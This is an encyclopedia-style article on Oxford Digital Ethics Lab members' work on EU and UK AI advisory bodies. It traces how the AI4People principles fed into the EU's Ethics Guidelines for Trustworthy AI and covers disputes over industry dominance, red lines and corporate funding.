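# Oxford Digital Ethics Lab members on EU and UK AI policy bodies

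## The lab, its members and the bodies they advised

The Digital Ethics Lab (DELab) was a research group at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Oxford department that studies the internet and society. The philosopher Luciano Floridi directed it from its launch in May 2017, and Cyber Security Oxford's staff page for Mariarosaria Taddeo, also a philosopher, lists her as deputy director. Members of the lab studied the ethics of data, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI), and some also sat on bodies that advised the European Union and the United Kingdom on those subjects. The most prominent of these bodies was the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed its 52 members in June 2018, and they wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines) of April 2019.

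The Oxford Internet Institute (2017) announced the lab in *Oxford Internet Institute Launches Digital Ethics Lab*, which listed 23 research areas, including algorithms, e-health, cyberconflicts and surveillance. The lab planned to do policy work from the start. Floridi offered outside parties "independent research, advice, solutions, and strategic options", and the institute referred to "translational research" on ethics and governance.

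In *The 2018 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab*, lab members Öhman and Watson (2019) explained translational ethics by analogy with translational medicine, which turns findings in biology into treatments. Translational ethics, they wrote, goes "from the whiteboard of academia to the desk of policy making". They took their definition of digital ethics from an earlier paper by Floridi and Taddeo, which described it as the study of moral problems in data (how people collect, share and use it), in algorithms (including AI and robots) and in the surrounding practices, such as programming, hacking and professional codes. They also called the field a "macroethics", meaning that it should treat these problems together and avoid separate, ad hoc rules for each. For instance, an audit of an algorithm soon raises questions about the duties of the people who designed it and those who chose to use it.

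The contributors to that yearbook, all members of the lab, had wide interests. Thomas King wrote on crime committed with AI, Corinne Cath on internet governance and human rights, Josh Cowls on online privacy, and Öhman on what happens to people's data after they die. Much of this work had little to do with government policy on AI, and only a few of the lab's members held public posts.

### What became of the lab

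The end of DELab is harder to date than its beginning. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Luciano Floridi*, a staff page, dates the directorship from May 2017 to June 2021 and Floridi's Oxford professorship from May 2013 to July 2023. But Exeter College's *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (2023), a notice from Floridi's Oxford college dated 26 June 2023, still has Floridi as the lab's current director. The institute's dates deserve more trust, since they come from the employer's own list of posts, while a congratulatory notice may well reuse an old biography. (The biography on the institute's page is out of date in just the same way.)

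The lab's yearbooks suggest that it changed its name before the move to Yale. *The 2021 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab* (Mökander and Ziosi, 2022), published in November 2022, presented all its contributors as members of DELab. Seven months later, Mazzi's *The 2022 Yearbook of the Digital Governance Research Group* (2023) used the new name in its title and in its description of the research group, although the publisher kept "Digital Ethics Lab Yearbook" as the series name. Most likely, Floridi's directorship ended in 2021 and much the same circle of researchers carried on for a while under another name. It is unclear whether Oxford ever formally closed the lab.

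Floridi then became founding director of Yale's Digital Ethics Center. According to the Yale Daily News' *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher*, the center started with a research team of five, three international fellows and two undergraduate assistants, and its first projects concerned chips for neural interfaces and national control of digital infrastructure. He still held the post when he advertised for postdoctoral researchers in *several postdocs available at Yale's Digital Ethics Center*, with a deadline of 1 March 2026. The University of Bologna has a similar unit, the Centre for Digital Ethics, whose *Members* page lists Floridi as a full professor.

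Taddeo stayed in Oxford, where she has been a professor since September 2023 and leads a research group on digital ethics and defence technologies, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*. Her group works on autonomous weapons, cyber conflict, surveillance and neurotechnology, a narrower programme than DELab's, and the Institute does not present it as the lab's continuation. So DELab no longer operates under its own name, and its former director and deputy director run separate groups on opposite sides of the Atlantic.

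### Advisory bodies, and two early European examples

None of the bodies on which lab members sat could make law. In the EU, the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) adopt, amend or reject laws that the Commission proposes, and in the UK, Parliament passes statutes. A regulator applies existing law to particular organisations, and can usually investigate them, order changes and impose fines. An advisory body writes reports and recommendations, which the institution that convened it may follow, rewrite or set aside. The expert group was an advisory body whose general task, as the Oxford Internet Institute described it in 2018, was to support the Commission's AI strategy, partly by drawing up recommendations on future policy.

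Floridi had done such work for the Commission well before the lab existed. In February 2012 the Commission's digital directorate began a one-year project called the Onlife Initiative. *The ONLIFE Initiative*, a short account of the project, names the Commission official Nicole Dewandre as its initiator and Floridi as chair of the interdisciplinary group that carried it out. Floridi coined "onlife" to describe a condition in which people can no longer sensibly separate their online and offline lives. The group used "concept reengineering", asking whether the concepts behind current policy, such as the public sphere, responsibility and personal identity, still fitted a permanently connected society.

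The Onlife group presented its *onlife Manifesto* in Brussels on 8 February 2013. The manifesto called for "rethinking the referential frameworks on which policies are built", and its opening section treated certain ideas inherited from modernity as obstacles to good policymaking. It contained no draft rules. Although the Commission had started the project and one of its officials had worked on it, the text did not commit the Commission to anything. In a footnote, the group took sole responsibility for the contents and stated that they did not reflect the EU's official opinion.

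Floridi's second early post was on the Ethics Advisory Group of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In September 2015 the EDPS published an opinion calling for a new digital ethics, and it then set up the group to develop the idea. The EDPS (2015) included in the group's terms of reference a premise that technology "should not dictate values and rights". The Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi Appointed to EU's New Ethics Advisory Group* (2016) announced Floridi as one of six members on 28 January 2016, more than a year before DELab opened.

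The group's final report, *Towards a Digital Ethics*, came out in January 2018. Four members signed it as authors, including the group's chair, the political philosopher J. Peter Burgess. Burgess, Floridi and colleagues (2018) thanked the other two members, Jaron Lanier and Antoinette Rouvroy, for advice and contributions. The EDPS (2018) then used the report as the basis for the questionnaire in a public consultation on digital ethics. This effect was modest, since the report shaped the questions a regulator put to the public but did not change anyone's legal duties.

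Experts on such groups often serve in a personal capacity, which means they give their own views, take no instructions from their employer, and commit only themselves when they sign. The EDPS asked for something close to this from its ethics group, whose members were unpaid and were to work "autonomously, free from any interference or conflict of interest". A university cannot treat such a seat as its own, though members still bring their theories and keep their funders, who in Floridi's case included technology companies as well as public bodies. Taddeo's work on a NATO team was different because she represented the United Kingdom.

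### Who sat where

Floridi's staff page at the Oxford Internet Institute lists 23 unpaid advisory posts at companies, foundations and public bodies, described collectively as service "as member or Chair". The roles below are the ones most relevant to EU and UK policy, along with AI4People, a think-tank project that contributed to that policy.

| Member | Body | Capacity | Dates | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
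| Floridi | Onlife group, European Commission | Chair | February 2012 to February 2013 | *The Onlife Manifesto* |
| Floridi | Ethics Advisory Group, EDPS | Member | January 2016 to January 2018 | *Towards a Digital Ethics* |
| Floridi | Data Ethics Group, Alan Turing Institute | Chair | From January 2017 | Research agenda and ethical guidance for the institute |
| Floridi | AI4People | Chair of the scientific committee | Appointment announced in 2018 | Five proposed principles for AI (2018) |
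| Floridi | Expert group (AI HLEG), European Commission | Ordinary member | From June 2018 | The Guidelines (April 2019); 33 policy and investment recommendations (June 2019) |
| Floridi | Parliamentary Commission on Technology Ethics, UK | Chair of the advisory board | Appointment announced in 2018 | Advice to the commission |
| Floridi | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), UK | Board member | Term not stated; the UK government set up the centre in 2018 | Advice to government |
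| Floridi | NHS Covid-19 App Data Ethics Advisory Board, UK | Member | 2020 | Advice on the contact-tracing app |
| Floridi | Ethics Committee, Digital Catapult (UK innovation agency) | Chair | Term not stated | Ethical advice within an AI innovation programme |
| Taddeo | NATO exploratory team on operational ethics | UK representative | 2018 to 2020 | Exploratory work on operational ethics |
| Taddeo | Ethics Advisory Panel, UK Ministry of Defence | Member | Since 2021 | Advice on defence AI |
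| Taddeo | Alan Turing Institute | Ethics fellow of Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory | 2021 to 2025 | Research on defence ethics |
| Cowls | Data Ethics Group, Alan Turing Institute | Member | Joined after January 2017 | As for Floridi's entry |

The count of expert-group recommendations comes from *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of AI policy around the world. Biographical notes are the evidence for two of Floridi's UK posts. The University of Oxford's *Showing articles associated with Luciano Floridi* covers the Covid-19 app board, and Digital Catapult's *Luciano Floridi* covers the ethics committee.

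Cowls is included because the 2018 yearbook establishes the link with the lab and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Josh Cowls* records membership of the Data Ethics Group. Cowls must have joined the group after it was founded, since Floridi (2017) does not list Cowls among the founding members announced that January in *Luciano Floridi to Chair Alan Turing Institute Data Ethics Group*. Jessica Morley, who published widely with Floridi, is left out for lack of similar evidence. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Jess Morley* confirms membership of DELab and a policy post at another Oxford research unit, but does not mention a seat on a public body.

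The parliamentary commission was less official than it sounds. Two members of Parliament, Darren Jones and Lee Rowley, created it after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. It seems to be the body that Floridi's staff page places within the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics. All-party groups are informal associations of members with no official standing in Parliament. The Oxford Internet Institute announced Floridi as chair of the commission's advisory board, but by 2023 Exeter College described him as chair of the commission itself.

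Floridi held all the EU seats, and two of them predate the lab. DELab as an organisation may therefore have played no part in an effect of Floridi's work in Brussels, even where the idea later appeared in the lab's publications.

### Four kinds of evidence

Claims that the lab shaped policy rest on four kinds of evidence: a seat on the body, wording that officials or experts adopted with a citation, testimony from participants, and ideas that remained in binding law.

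A seat on one of these bodies is the easiest form of involvement to document. It shows that the member could read drafts, object to them and propose text, but not that anyone listened or that the member attended often. One of 52 members has less influence over a text than one of four signatories, and a chair can steer an agenda in ways that an ordinary member cannot.

Borrowed wording is more direct evidence of influence. If a document repeats a distinctive phrase and cites the work it came from, its drafters almost certainly knew that work and chose to use it. Rare words are much more useful here than common ones, because nobody can trace "fairness" to a single philosopher, whereas Floridi coined "onlife", which later appeared in the title of a Commission-sponsored manifesto. As that example also shows, a text can adopt a word without changing any policy. Drafters may also cite a work as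 a courtesy, to support a view they already held. And official texts often cite few sources, so a missing footnote is weak evidence that a work had no influence.

Participants can fill some of these gaps because they know who argued for what in meetings that left no public record. But they also have reputations to protect, and they tend to be generous in acknowledgements. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), the Alan Turing Institute's guide for the UK public sector, thanks the Data Ethics Group as "a tremendous source of insight and inspiration". The contact was evidently real and welcome, but the acknowledgement doesn't identify any idea that the guide took from the group, whose founding members came from Warwick, Cambridge, London and Edinburgh as well as Oxford. People's accounts of their own influence need even more care. Floridi's staff page, which switches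 to the first person at one point, credits the Onlife project as the basis for a 2014 call for research proposals on a "Human-centric Digital Age" under Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme. That may well be right, but confirmation would have to come from the text of the call or the officials who wrote it.

Ideas matter most in practice when they become binding law, because companies and authorities then have to comply, but their origins are also hardest to establish there. After the expert group finished the Guidelines, officials, ministers, members of the European Parliament and many lobbyists worked on the EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and the legislature adopted in 2024. An idea that survived this process may have had several independent sources, and its content may have changed even if its name did not. To credit the lab with a clause of the Act,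 one would want to trace its wording back through the Commission's proposal and the Guidelines to something a lab member had published first, and preferably find a drafter who remembers taking it from there.

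## How five proposed principles became the EU's four

In February 2018, four months before the Commission appointed its expert group, the think tank Atomium-EISMD launched AI4People, a project on what it called a "Good AI Society". That November, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) published the findings of the project's scientific committee in *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*. The findings were five ethical principles for AI and 20 recommendations for governments, companies and professional bodies. Twenty-two days later, the expert group released a draft of the Guidelines with the same five principles, but the final version, published in April 2019, has four.

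### Sorting 47 principles

Floridi and colleagues thought that writing another list of AI principles from scratch would be "potentially redundant" because plenty of organisations had already published their own, so they compared six existing documents. Two were the Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference held under the Future of Life Institute, and the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI. Another was a treatise on ethical design from the engineers' association IEEE. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the Commission, had issued a statement on AI in March 2018, and a committee of the UK House of Lords had proposed five principles that April. The last was the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, academics and civil society groups. Together the six documents yielded 47 principles.

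Floridi and Cowls's 2019 paper, *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, presents the same synthesis and explains the choice of documents. Each document had to be recent, deal with AI's effects on society as a whole, and come from a reputable body of at least national scope with a range of stakeholders. These criteria are sensible, but they favour texts that committees wrote at about the same time for about the same audience. That makes the "impressive and reassuring degree of coherence" reported in the AI4People article less surprising.

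To organise the 47 principles, Floridi and colleagues borrowed four headings from medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had made them standard. Beneficence means acting for the patient's good, and non-maleficence means not harming the patient. Autonomy is the patient's right to accept or refuse treatment. Justice concerns the fair distribution of treatments and other resources. Floridi and colleagues turned to medicine because they considered bioethics the branch of applied ethics most like digital ethics.

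Autonomy shows how the sorting worked. Floridi and colleagues looked for counterparts to the medical principle and found explicit ones in four of the six documents:

- The Montreal Declaration called for AI that promotes the autonomy of people and controls the autonomy of computers.
- The EGE wrote that autonomous systems must not impair people's freedom to set their own standards and live by them.
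- The Asilomar principles left it to humans to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems".
- The Lords committee wanted nobody to give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

Floridi and colleagues drew a common idea from these statements and called it "meta-autonomy". People should keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves and which to hand over to a machine, and they should be able to take a delegated decision back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. This goes somewhat beyond the medical principle. Patients usually lose autonomy involuntarily, through illness or incapacity, whereas users of AI give some of it up on purpose.

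The example also shows how much the sorting depended on judgement. The Lords committee's principle is at least as much about harm as about autonomy, so it would have fitted just as well under non-maleficence. Almost any ethical statement about AI would fit under one of these broad headings, so the fact that all 47 principles did is only weak evidence that the headings are the right ones.

However, some of the material did not fit the medical scheme. According to Floridi and colleagues, all six documents referred to a need to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone to account for them, though in different terms: "transparency" in the Asilomar principles, "accountability" in the EGE's statement, and "intelligibility" in the Lords report. The article combines these demands in a fifth principle, explicability, which covers both intelligibility (how a system works) and accountability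 (who is responsible for the way it works).

The argument for adding the principle is that the other four depend on it. Nobody can tell whether a system is doing good or harm without some understanding of what it does. People cannot sensibly decide whether to delegate a decision unless they know how the machine would act in their place. Justice requires that somebody answer for a bad outcome, which requires some idea of why it happened. Floridi and colleagues also saw a difference from medicine, where it is clear who is the doctor and who is the patient. With AI, a few people design systems that change the lives of nearly everyone else, and the same person may be in either group at different times.

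### The expert group's mandate and timetable

Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the expert group at the Commission, gives the fullest account of how it worked in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She explains that the Commission called for experts in March 2018 and asked the group to write voluntary ethics guidelines and to recommend policies and investments. The Commission wanted the group to build on the abstract principles already in circulation and turn them into something a developer could use.

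The group also had very little time. It first met on 28 June 2018 and had to produce a draft by the end of the year and a revised version three months later. It held nine meetings, some lasting two days, before adopting the Guidelines. Its rules called for decisions by consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. Even so, the Guidelines carry a notice on their first page that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in them.

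A finished synthesis of the best-known lists must have appealed to a group in this position. The expert group had easy access to one because Floridi, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, who co-wrote the AI4People article, were members. The article was submitted to the journal on 28 October and published on 26 November, between the group's November and December meetings, but these four knew its contents earlier. Floridi and Cowls had posted a preliminary paper on recommendations for AI ethics on 19 June, nine days before the group first met.

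### The draft of December 2018

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, lists the five principles under their AI4People names, each with a short gloss: beneficence ("do good"), non-maleficence ("do no harm"), autonomy ("preserve human agency"), justice ("be fair") and explicability ("operate transparently"). The group described the AI4People survey in the main text and wrote that the principles "have been proposed and justified by the abovementioned project". It said it used them because it believed in "the benefits of convergence". In its view, a short list could cover most of what various groups had proposed and make clear what all the proposals were for.

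In the footnotes to its chapter on principles, the group cited the AI4People article four times, for the survey, the five principles, the idea that "environmental friendliness" is a stronger standard than sustainability, and explicability. In the last of these notes, the group wrote that the literature "normally speaks of 'explainability'" and that the AI4People article introduced the broader concept. In another footnote, it traced the remaining four principles to Beauchamp and Childress. The footnotes are an unusually clear record of borrowing for an official document, and they establish beyond reasonable doubt that the draft used AI4People's work.

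The borrowing was a little careless in places. The draft counts the EGE's nine principles "as well as 36 other ethical principles", which makes 45, but the article counted 47. Its footnote defines explicability as covering intelligibility and explainability, which are nearly the same thing, whereas the article had paired intelligibility with accountability. The group also added ideas of its own. Under explicability it asked for "business model transparency", meaning that people should know the intentions of a system's developers and operators, and it made explicability a precondition for informed consent.

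The draft had two foundations, AI4People's synthesis and fundamental rights. The expert group wrote that these rights, as set out in the EU treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights, "provide the bedrock for the formulation of ethical principles". In its example, the right to human dignity recognises that every person has inherent worth. The principle of autonomy follows, because people with such worth should be free to make choices about their own lives. Informed consent is then a value that puts autonomy into practice.

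The group worked through this chain only for autonomy. It did not show which rights lead to beneficence or explicability, and took both principles from AI4People along with that project's justification. So although the group said in the draft that it derived its principles from rights, it mostly sorted existing lists under headings from medical ethics. Elsewhere in the same chapter, it called ethics "the foundation for, as well as a complement to, fundamental rights", which reverses the order of derivation.

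### Consultation and final text

The consultation on the draft closed on 1 February 2019. The web page that accompanied the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), records more than 500 comments. Representatives of the member states gave their views at a meeting in January. In March, the European Parliament (2019) published slides by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group. The slides list the next steps as processing the comments, picking out the major points for discussion, and preparing a summary of the feedback with the group's replies. The group released that summary with the final Guidelines on 8 April.

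Many commenters complained that the draft ran ethics and law together. Some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to keep binding rules away. In response, as Smuha recounts, the group set up a small legal task force to go through the text. The draft had defined trustworthy AI by two components, an "ethical purpose" (which included obeying the law) and technical robustness. The final version has three, and AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. The group also added a section on conflicts between principles, with the warning that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may trade them off. (The expression "red lines", for uses of AI that some members wanted to rule out, does not appear in the final text, as AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports.)

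The principles changed as follows.

| | AI4People article, November 2018 | Draft Guidelines, December 2018 | Final Guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing good | Beneficence | Beneficence | No principle; a sentence on wellbeing |
| Avoiding harm | Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence | Prevention of harm |
| Human choice | Autonomy | Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy |
| Fair treatment | Justice | Justice | Fairness |
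| Understanding and answerability | Explicability | Explicability | Explicability |
| Stated basis | Six documents compared with the four principles of bioethics | Fundamental rights as "bedrock", with the principles themselves taken from AI4People | Fundamental rights in the EU Charter and international human rights law |
| Earlier ethical work credited | The six documents | AI4People, the EGE, Beauchamp and Childress | The EGE's statement, according to Smuha |

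Explicability is the only principle that kept its name. The group replaced the vocabulary of medical ethics with plainer words closer to legal language, and it based all four principles on fundamental rights. In December it had based them on both rights and AI4People's survey, so relying on rights alone was a change of emphasis. Smuha describes choosing a rights-based approach as an important step towards agreement, since members who differed about ethics could at least accept the rights that EU law already recognised.

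Beneficence lost its place on the list, but its content did not vanish. Where the draft had a principle that AI systems should improve "individual and collective wellbeing", the final text has a sentence to the same effect just before the four principles. Part of the content also moved down a level, to the practical requirements that the group derived from its principles. The draft had ten of these and the final version has seven, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists as:

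1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

Most of the reduction came from merging requirements. Robustness joined safety, for example, and privacy joined data governance. The requirement on societal and environmental wellbeing has no counterpart among the draft's ten. It covers sustainability, effects on society and democracy, and benefits to "all human beings, including future generations", much of which the December draft had placed under beneficence. It also mentions "environmental friendliness", a phrase the draft had credited to AI4People, but which is too common to prove much by itself.

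Explicability, by contrast, remained a principle, but no requirement bears its name. Its two halves are split between two requirements, as they were in the draft. Transparency covers explaining how a system works, and accountability covers auditing it and compensating people for harm. This matters because the requirements got most of the official attention. On the day the Guidelines came out, the Commission adopted a formal communication supporting the seven requirements and encouraging developers and users of AI to apply them. The Commission's web page on the Guidelines sets out each requirement but does not list the four principles.

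### Why beneficence went

According to a footnote in Smuha's article, the group's most controversial points included whether to list artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can) as a concern and whether to include the "principle of beneficence". The footnote adds that divisions on such points often did not follow the lines between industry, academia and civil society. So members argued about beneficence, apparently not as blocs, and it did not simply drop out during editing. Smuha does not report what either side said.

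The most likely explanation is that beneficence fit poorly with the rights-based approach. Rights mostly limit what companies and authorities may do to people, and sometimes establish what they owe to particular people. They do not obviously support a general duty to do good, which would be a strange requirement for the maker of a music recommendation system. Prevention of harm, respect for autonomy and fairness are much easier to connect to the Charter.

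The draft's wording may have made things worse. Its paragraph on beneficence asked, within a few lines, for both "wealth maximization" and an equal distribution of economic opportunity, which gave members with quite different politics something to object to. Commenters also disagreed about whether the draft was too optimistic or too negative about AI, and a principle about AI's benefits would have been an obvious target for those who found it too optimistic. These are guesses from the texts, and more than one could be right.

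### How much of this was the lab's?

AI4People claims that the expert group "adopted" its framework. This is fair for the draft, in which the group used all five principles under their original names and cited the source, but too strong for the final Guidelines. By then the group had removed one principle, renamed three and changed the stated justification.

Even if the EU had adopted all five principles, the framework would not have been DELab's alone. Only two of the article's 13 authors, Floridi and Cowls, gave the Oxford Internet Institute as their affiliation. They probably did much of the intellectual work, since they are listed first, Floridi chaired the committee, and the two later presented the synthesis under their names alone. But the others included lawyers, computer scientists and a researcher at IBM, and the article does not record who contributed which idea. The three co-authors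 who joined Floridi on the expert group could also have argued for the principles there without Oxford's help.

Four of the five principles came from Beauchamp and Childress. Three of those four survive in the final text, but they are too common to be good evidence of anyone's influence. Explicability is better evidence, since the draft credits the word to AI4People and the final text, published in April, keeps it. AI4People added the name and the argument that one principle should cover both understanding and accountability, but the documents it surveyed already contained both demands.

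Smuha's account also gives priority to another body, the EGE. At the expert group's first meeting in June 2018, an EGE representative presented the EGE's statement on AI. Smuha calls the statement the expert group's first input "of theoretical nature" and says the expert group built on it throughout its work. Smuha mentions AI4People only in a footnote, as one of several examples of non-governmental initiatives. As a Commission official, Smuha may have been inclined to stress the role of the Commission's own advisers, but was writing in a personal capacity and had followed the drafting from the inside. In any case, the first meeting took place five months before the AI4People article came out.

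The EGE's nine principles were among the 47 that AI4People sorted, so the expert group received them both directly and through Floridi and colleagues' synthesis. The EGE had based its principles on the EU treaties and the Charter. The final Guidelines are explicitly based on fundamental rights, and in that respect they are closer to the EGE's work than to AI4People. AI4People's influence is clearer in the wording of the principles, though by April 2019 it was mainly limited to the word "explicability".

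## Power inside the EU expert group, and what reached EU law

Floridi had one seat on the expert group, while companies and their trade associations had about half the seats. Critics inside and outside the group argued that industry had used its seats to weaken the Guidelines, and that some of the academics, including Floridi, took too much money from technology companies to count as independent.

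### Composition

The European Commission's call for applications provided for an expert group of up to 30 members. The Commission then chose 52 from nearly 500 applicants, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). Palladino, in *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*, breaks the 52 down by formal status. Nineteen served in a personal capacity, 30 represented organisations such as companies, universities and trade unions, one spoke for small digital businesses, and two came from EU bodies.

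Sources differ on the expert group's membership. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that monitors automated decision-making, counted 23 company representatives, or 26 with the lobbying associations. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also gives 26 business representatives, but among 56 members. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022), a commissioner's reply to a parliamentary question, gives a final membership of 50.

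| Count | Total | Business | Academia | Civil society | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch, on the Guidelines' publication | 52 | 26 | Not given | 10 (consumer and civil rights organisations) | Not given |
| EUobserver, April 2022 | 56 | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| Breton, final membership | 50 | 23 | 17 | 6 | 4 |

Turnover probably explains the different totals. Breton explained that the Commission replaced departing members from a reserve list, choosing people of similar background where possible. AlgorithmWatch was a member until October 2018, and the European Trade Union Confederation joined only after a subsidiary union withdrew. EUobserver may have counted everyone who ever served, which would give more than 52, but it did not explain its figure. In any case, business had between 46% and 50% of the seats.

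Industry's share of the influence may have been larger than its share of the seats. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told AlgorithmWatch that the group's composition was "too industry-dominated". AlgorithmWatch pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect present three times, through its own expert, its membership of the trade association DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. EUobserver reported, citing internal documents, that the Commission had first intended to appoint more people from civil society and fewer from companies.

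Breton defended the group's membership by arguing that it had to recommend policies and investments as well as write the Guidelines, so it needed companies of different sizes and sectors, alongside people who knew about research, data protection and law. DigitalEurope's director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, called it "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group". This is a reasonable case for including many businesses, but it doesn't explain why a group that had grown to 52 had only about six members from civil society, or why AlgorithmWatch could find just four experts in ethics.

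### The dispute over red lines

Early on, the group asked two of its members to define red lines: Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. They held several workshops and produced a list that, according to AlgorithmWatch, included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

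Metzinger told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, then told him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He said industry representatives had insisted, "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Metzinger was complaining publicly before the Guidelines came out. His slides for a European Parliament event on 19 March 2019 include the line "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more."

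Metzinger is the only source for the ultimatum. Pachl supports the broader story and told AlgorithmWatch that Bonefeld-Dahl made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment then and did not answer EUobserver in 2022, so industry's version is missing. But companies did not win every argument. When Google's representative, Jacob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of Google's ethics guidelines into the group's recommendations, other members refused.

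Instead of red lines, the final text has "critical concerns", including the scoring of citizens. Gry Hasselbalch, a member of the group and co-founder of the organisation DataEthics.eu, thought this was defensible. In *A human centric approach to AI*, she argued that uses such as mass scoring and autonomous weapons "need more than an ethics guideline" and called for firm policy and regulation. She judged the negotiation a success overall because members with very different interests had agreed to put people first. But she called for an end to secrecy in ethics initiatives generally, including about how they select members and which interests shape their texts.

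The Guidelines treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so Metzinger exaggerated a little when he told AlgorithmWatch that they contained no non-negotiable principles. But a developer cannot tell from an absolute right to dignity whether a particular facial recognition system is acceptable, as they could have from a list of forbidden uses.

Metzinger, like some commenters on the draft, complained of "ethics washing" and accused companies of using ethical debate to delay regulation. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reports his call for universities to take the debate out of industry's hands. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best text on the subject in the world.

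There is some evidence that work on the voluntary Guidelines delayed legislation. AlgorithmWatch reported that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the Guidelines in time. The suspension suited companies that wanted no new rules, but the Guidelines did not prevent legislation, as the Commission proposed a binding law only two years after they appeared.

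### Floridi's position

Floridi's position in the argument over red lines does not appear in Metzinger's public statements or the press reports. His part in a separate dispute over long-term risks is better documented. Metzinger and others had written a passage about the possibility of AI systems one day becoming independent of people, or developing consciousness or a morality of their own. According to AlgorithmWatch, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave the group unless it removed these concerns. The final Guidelines have only a footnote recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic.

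Floridi later confirmed the gist of this in *The European Legislation on AI* (2021), writing that he was "among those who strongly insisted" on removing references to "artificial consciousness" and machines with "subjective experience" from the first draft. He considered them unscientific and thought that scare stories had distracted the group. He did not mention a threat to leave. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, gives some of the losing side's account, recalling late drafting with Metzinger that did not make it into the final text.

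This is the clearest documented case of Floridi changing the Guidelines through argument inside the group, though the change was a deletion and he had allies. It also complicates the picture of industry forcing its wishes on academics. The group worked by consensus, so any member's threat to leave could be effective, and in this case two academics reportedly used that threat against another academic.

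In a 2021 article, Floridi described the abuse of real-time biometric identification by police as a "bad thing" that should not be put into operation. He also warned that a ban on AI that manipulates behaviour might cover harmless systems if enforced too strictly. He therefore supported at least one firm prohibition by 2021, but this doesn't establish what he said in 2018 or 2019.

### Corporate money and independence

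EUobserver reported that Google and Microsoft funded DELab. Floridi had also declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles that appeared while he was on the expert group. In 2019 he joined Google's advisory council on the responsible development of AI. Google cancelled the council a week after announcing it, following a public outcry.

EUobserver found that at least nine of the group's academics and civil society representatives belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. The policy researcher Andrea Renda, for instance, held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe throughout his time in the group. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that criticised industry's dominance and pushed for red lines, also took money from technology companies.

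According to Breton's answer, experts who served in a personal capacity had to show an "absence of circumstances that could give rise to a conflict of interest". They submitted declarations of interest, which Breton said the Commission had scrutinised. When EUobserver asked to see the declarations, the Commission refused, saying they contained personal data. Outsiders therefore cannot check what Floridi or anyone else declared, or how carefully officials examined the declarations.

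Floridi told EUobserver that he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders". Renda said that Google had never interfered in his work. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology companies to that of tobacco companies, argued in the same article that funding can influence policymaking without changing anyone's mind. In his view, academics who distrust these companies are less likely to apply for posts that the companies pay for, so friendlier views become overrepresented in universities and in policymaking.

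Floridi's reply does not answer this argument, because the selection effect would occur even if every funded researcher were sincere and free from interference. Abdalla's argument is a criticism of how the Commission put the group together, and it cannot show that funding altered any particular opinion of Floridi's or any sentence of the Guidelines. The Commission's own standard covered circumstances that *could* create a conflict, so an assurance that no funder had interfered would not be enough to satisfy it. Publishing the declarations would have helped Floridi as much as his critics.

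### A study of the group's influence

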